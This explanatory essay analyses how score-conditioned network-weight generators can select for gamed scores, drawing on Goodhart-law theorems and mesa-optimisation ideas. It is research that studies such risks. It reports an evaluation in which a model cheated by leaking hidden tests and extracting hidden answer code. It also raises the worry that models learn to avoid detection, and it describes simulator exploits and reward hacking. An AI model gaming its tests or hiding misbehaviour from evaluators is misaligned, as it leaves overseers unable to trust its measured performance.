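In an invented population of networks, higher scores are better and true performance follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 9,999 networks in every 10,000, the measured score equals the true performance. The remaining one has a gamed or corrupted score. It may exploit a flaw in the test, or someone may have mislabelled it, as apparently happened in Hopper Controller. These bad scores are unrelated to true performance and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

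Among the networks with score s, the gamed share is

0.0001·g(s) / (0.0001·g(s) + 0.9999·h(s))

where h(s) is the density of honest scores at s and g(s) is the density of gamed ones. At a score of 5, h is about 0.0000015 and g is about 0.048, so gamed networks outnumber honest ones by about three to one.

| Score | Gamed share at exactly this score | Gamed share at this score or higher | Average true performance at exactly this score |
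|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 40% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.99% | 0.01 |

About one in a billion honest networks scores above 6, compared with about 12% of gamed networks, so most networks that score above 6 are gamed even though gamed networks are rarer overall. As the requested score increases, average true performance rises to a peak of about 3.9 for requests near 4.1, then collapses. The generated networks still achieve every requested score, so all the points on a plot of achieved against requested score would lie on the diagonal.

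G.pt, GoGePo and UDRLPG take an exact value as the request. Requesting "at least 4" would be riskier than requesting exactly 4, because it would also admit all the gamed networks that score 8 or 12.

Cleaning the data helps, but less at higher scores. If a filter removes nine out of ten gamed networks, their share falls from 77% to 25% at a score of 5, but is still 98% at a score of 6.

Russo gives an exact formula for this kind of trade-off. It compares the improvement from imitating whatever passes a stand-in test with the improvement from imitating true success:

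improvement with stand-in / improvement with true success = √(Ĩ/I) · ρ

Ĩ measures how much the options differ in their chance of passing the stand-in test, relative to the average chance. I is the same quantity for true success, and ρ is the correlation between passing the test and true success. The formula applies here because picking a network from a collection is a single decision. In the example, raising the cutoff from "at least 3" to "at least 6" makes the square root 11 times larger, because a stricter test separates networks more sharply. But ρ drops from 0.12 to almost zero, so the improvement disappears.

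### How heavy the error's tail is

The example depends on its invented numbers. More generally, the measured score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true performance and X is the error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the average of V among options that score at least t, as t grows without limit. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They prove two results, both assuming that V and X are independent.

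The first covers heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are relatively common. It requires that V has a finite mean and that X is "subexponential", meaning that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be much lighter than the tail of X:

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1

The average V of the selected options then approaches the average over all options, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random.

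The second result applies when X has a very light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, so that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average of V among the selected options grows without limit.

For example, a network with a true performance of 2 needs an error of t − 2 to reach a score of t, while a network with a true performance of 0 needs an error of t.

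| Tail of the error | Advantage of the better network at t = 10 | At t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 2 times as likely to pass | 1.06 times |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = e^(−x) | 7.4 times | 7.4 times |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 80 million times | far greater still |

With the heavy tail, the better network's advantage vanishes as the cutoff rises, so selection stops favouring true performance. The advantage keeps growing with the normal tail and stays fixed with an exponential tail, an intermediate case that neither theorem covers. In the exponential case, if true performance V is a standard normal variable, its average among the selected networks levels off at 1 while the measured score keeps rising.

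These results describe the limit, which a user may never reach. Suppose that the gamed networks in the first example keep their true performance as part of the score and add an independent normal error with variance 24, so their scores again have variance 25. The gamed shares in the table stay the same, but the error is now independent and light-tailed, so by the second theorem average true performance must eventually grow without bound. It first falls from 3.9 to about 0.25 at a score of 6. Beyond that, each extra point of score adds only 0.04 points of true performance, and a user would have to request a score of nearly 100 to get back to 3.9.

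Independence is also a strong assumption. In an earlier blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas expect it to fail in practice, for instance because ambitious plans vary more in quality and are also harder to evaluate. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues give a case where light-tailed errors still stop true performance, V, from rising. V is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The most extreme scores then come almost entirely from networks inside that band. They state that the average of V tends to 0. The calculation gives a limit of 1, because selection still favours the best networks within the band, but their conclusion holds because V can't rise any further. If the error instead applies only when V lies between −2 and −1, the average tends to −1, which is worse than choosing networks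 at random.

This case seems closer than the heavy-tailed one to what could happen with weight generators. A network can exploit its test without being good at the task, and an exploit may raise scores most for networks that never learned the task.

Nobody seems to have measured the tail of the error for scores attached to network weights. The nearest evidence concerns reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. Kwa and colleagues collected the rewards one such model gave 16,000 generated texts and found them roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also point out that optimising a language model too hard against a reward model can still make it worse, and they suspect this is because error and true quality are not independent. For stored policies, a first step would be to score every network on a second, independently built test and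 look at the largest disagreements between the two scores.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so strictly speaking it has no heavy tail, but bounded scores have a simpler problem. Suppose no digit-reading network of a given layout can legitimately get below 3% error. Any network with a measured error of 1% must then have got that score some other way, such as through test images that leaked into its training data, the scanner marks described in the first section, or a typing mistake in the records. Perfect inference conditioned on a 1% error would return only those networks, however rare they are.

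Heavy tails also make averages misleading. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a distribution can be almost identical to the original and still have an arbitrarily high average score. For example, if one in every 1,000 networks from a generator has a glitched score of 10,000 and the rest are ordinary, the generator's average rises by 10. Keeping the generator close to its training data would not prevent this, but reporting the median score would reveal it.

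### Whether real generators get that far

Real generators are much worse at inference than the ideal one, and that may protect their users. On MNIST, G.pt's performance appears to level off near that of its ordinary finished networks. In a collection of 10,000 networks from the first example, the best honest score would typically be about 3.9. A generator that can't exceed that score stays in a range where about 3% of the networks are gamed, below the scores of 5 and 6 where gamed networks predominate.

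This is a good reply as long as the top score in the training data belongs to an honest network. In about one such collection in five, it belongs to a gamed one. The problem is worse in larger collections. A collection of a million networks would contain about 100 gamed ones, the best of which would typically score about 12.5, compared with 4.9 for the best honest network. A request for 10 would then lie within the training range, and a generator that saturates near the best score in its data would saturate at a gamed score. G.pt's collections all contain more than a million networks.

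How much a generator would learn from 100 networks in a million depends on how it samples its training examples. G.pt picks runs at random, so it would rarely train on them. UDRLPG and the model inversion networks of Kumar and Levine give high-scoring examples far more weight, which is sensible if the scores are right but harmful otherwise.

Loops are more vulnerable to exploits than single requests because each new request depends on earlier returns. GoGePo, for example, can request 20 more than the best return so far. If one policy exploits a simulator bug to collect 900, while the best policy that doesn't exploit the simulator has a return of 200, the next request is for 920. Running the policy again would reveal a lucky episode, but an exploit works every time, so the request stays high. The evaluator also learns from the exploiting policy as a genuine example of a return of 900.

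On the other hand, a generator trained only on honest networks has no information about an exploit that none of them uses. The example simply assumes that its ideal generator has information about gamed networks. A real generator that extends the trend among honest networks would most likely produce an improved network or a broken one. It could still produce an exploit by accident, particularly if the trend already points toward one, as with Hopper policies that collect the survival bonus by standing still.

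### A check on fresh photographs

Peebles and colleagues made the only direct check of whether requesting a lower loss brings a real improvement. G.pt was trained with test losses as labels, so it might have overfit to CIFAR-10's test images. To check, they tested networks that G.pt had generated for a range of requested losses on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. Networks generated for lower requested losses had lower losses on the new photographs too.

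The generated networks did worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't count against G.pt because the stored networks did too. The best checkpoint in the collection had a loss of 1.07 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 1.51 on CIFAR-10.1.

This is good evidence that requests within or near the training range select for real skill at recognising these kinds of photographs. It is a weaker test of the danger described above, because the measured losses contained little error to select for. Ordinary training produced the checkpoints without using the test images. If the loss on a single image has a standard deviation of about 1, the average over 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.01. Chance would then lower the loss of even the luckiest of 11 million checkpoints by only about 0.05, which is small compared with the range of losses in the collection, from about 2.3 down to 1.07.

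Testing on CIFAR-10.1 would also miss a flaw common to both sets of photographs. If aeroplanes nearly always appear against blue sky in both, a network that detects only sky would still score well on aeroplanes. And because G.pt has difficulty reaching losses better than those in its training data, the test provides no evidence about networks that outperform every network in that data.

### Cheating in a current system

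Gamed scores are common enough to distort the measurement of large models. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In some tasks the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

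| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

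The result bears on how people would label a collection of capable networks, although it involved no weight generator and nobody requested a time horizon. The same checkpoint could be labeled with a time horizon of 11 hours or of more than 270, depending on whether cheating counts as success. If it does, the networks that cheat most effectively get the highest scores, and a request for a long time horizon selects for them.

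Counting detected cheating as failure is better, but it leaves the undetected cases in the data with their full scores. The filter in the first example removed 90% of the gamed networks, yet 98% of the remaining networks with a score of 6 were still gamed. METR has a related worry that if future models show far less misbehaviour, it might be because they have learned to avoid detection.

No published experiment with G.pt, GoGePo, UDRLPG or the Hopper Controller benchmark shows an out-of-range request producing a network that games its measured score. The researchers looked for such a network only in the check on CIFAR-10.1. The danger is an inference from probability theory and from the behaviour of systems trained in other ways.

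### The request is not the network's goal

A user who requests a return of 500 may imagine a policy that tries to earn 500. But the request is an input to the generator. When a GoGePo policy runs, it receives sensor readings and outputs motor commands. The number 500 isn't among its inputs, and its weights need not represent it in any form. (A decision transformer is different, because it receives the remaining return at every step.)

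*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. It calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers don't search internally either.

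Training may produce a network that itself performs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective of that search the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training the base objective. The two can differ. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the network does, so any search it performs follows the mesa-objective.

A weight generator involves more objectives to distinguish. For G.pt on MNIST, SGD lowered the classification loss of the stored networks, and G.pt's training lowered the squared difference between predicted and stored weights. The user then requested a loss of 0. The generated classifier computes none of these quantities when it classifies a digit. Its weights are similar to those SGD found, so it behaves similarly to the networks SGD trained.

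GoGePo trains its generator to make the evaluator's prediction match the requested return, so the process that produces the policy targets predictions. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping a system's parts from working against each other or optimising for unintended goals. MIRI, a research institute that studies this problem, asks how to get a subsystem to do X rather than convince the wider system that it is doing X. Here the subsystem is the generated network, which the wider system evaluates only by its score, and a requested return specifies that score without specifying the behaviour that produces it.

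### Networks with the same score and different goals

Many networks can get the same score on one test and behave differently elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same return in training. They behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects. Real agents made a similar mistake in the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained them on levels with a coin at the far end, and when the coin was moved, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

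Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of door-seeking and red-seeking policies, and both kinds have the same distribution of returns. A generator that samples correctly produces both kinds equally often at every requested return, so requesting a higher return doesn't indicate which goal the user meant.

If one kind of network does slightly better in training, asking for a higher return strongly favours that kind. Red-seekers might do better, for example, because red may be easier to spot from a distance than the shape of a door. If there are equally many of each kind, and returns are normally distributed with mean 0 for door-seekers and 0.5 for red-seekers, both with standard deviation 1, then the ratio of red-seekers to door-seekers at a return of s is e^(0.5s − 0.125).

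| Requested return | Share of red-seekers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 6 | 95% |

Every policy does reach the doors in the training mazes, so its return has not been gamed or corrupted, and a second test in similar mazes would confirm it. Only a maze with blue doors would show whether a policy seeks doors or seeks red. Selecting for an extreme return could also favor the policies that seek doors, if seeking doors worked slightly better than seeking red.

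A policy generated from an out-of-range request differs from every policy in the collection, so tests of those policies are a poor guide to what it will do in a new maze. It seems more likely to steer badly than to pursue an unusual goal well, because a policy has to get much more right to do the latter. Still, it might head for something that none of the stored policies sought.

### Whether to expect a goal-directed network

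The red-seeking agent might be an optimiser that plans a route to the nearest red object, or it might follow a simple rule such as turning towards red. Its score doesn't show which, because whether it is an optimiser depends on the computation inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues give several conditions under which training should favour search, and these conditions can also be applied to weight generators.

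One is a varied environment. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. If training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy, and building a network that performs x bits of search when it runs costs f(x) bits, each situation receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 1,000, and that building search uses 200 of those bits but adds 10 bits in each situation. With 5 situations, each gets 200 bits without search and 170 with it. With 50 situations, each gets 20 bits without search and 26 with it. In this toy model, search helps when there are more than 20 situations. Swimmer and Cartpole present nearly the same situation in every episode, so a policy has little to gain from planning.

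Hubinger and colleagues also hypothesise that reliably reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum amount of optimisation, which could make requests for high scores favour search. In the first example, about one honest network in 740 scores above 3, which takes 9.5 bits of selection. An honest score above 6 takes 30 bits. In a varied environment, some of the additional 20 bits could come from a network that plans for itself. But a gamed network with a score above 6 takes only about 16 bits, so the same reasoning favours an exploit first.

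A second condition is pressure towards compact solutions. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favours brains with a compact design because it shapes them through a much smaller amount of DNA. They note that ordinary deep learning has no such bottleneck because it adjusts the weights directly. GoGePo arguably reintroduces one, since a single small network produces every block of a policy's hidden layers. G.pt does not obviously do so, since it is far larger than the networks it generates. It is unknown whether such a bottleneck leads to search or just to more regular weights.

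The size and layout of the generated networks are strong reasons not to expect them to search. An MNIST classifier with ten hidden units makes a single pass from pixels to digit. GoGePo's policies have two hidden layers and no memory from one step to the next, so they can't build up a plan over several steps. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they expected memory and larger networks to make search more likely, and that they expected search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

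Extrapolation is also unlikely to produce a network that performs search. Ordinary training finds a complicated algorithm only if partial versions already improve the score, and a search procedure may need most of its parts before it is useful. A weight generator could in principle produce the complete procedure directly, but it learns from networks produced by ordinary training or a similar gradual process. If none of them performs search, the generator would have to assemble a working search procedure by extending the trend in their weights, without an example in the data.

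This objection no longer holds if the collection already contains goal-directed networks. A generator trained on checkpoints of capable agents could reproduce their planning and their goals. Requesting a high score would then make it more likely to produce networks whose goals lead to the best scores on the test. No weight generator that takes a requested score has produced networks of this kind.

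Even with the small systems, researchers could study goals without looking inside the weights. They could train maze policies with red doors, train a generator on those policies, request returns inside and outside the training range, and run every generated policy in mazes with blue doors. If the share of policies that head for red objects rose with the requested return, requesting higher returns would be selecting for the wrong goal. If the policies stopped reaching anything, extrapolation would have destroyed their navigation skill, and their choice of goal would not matter.
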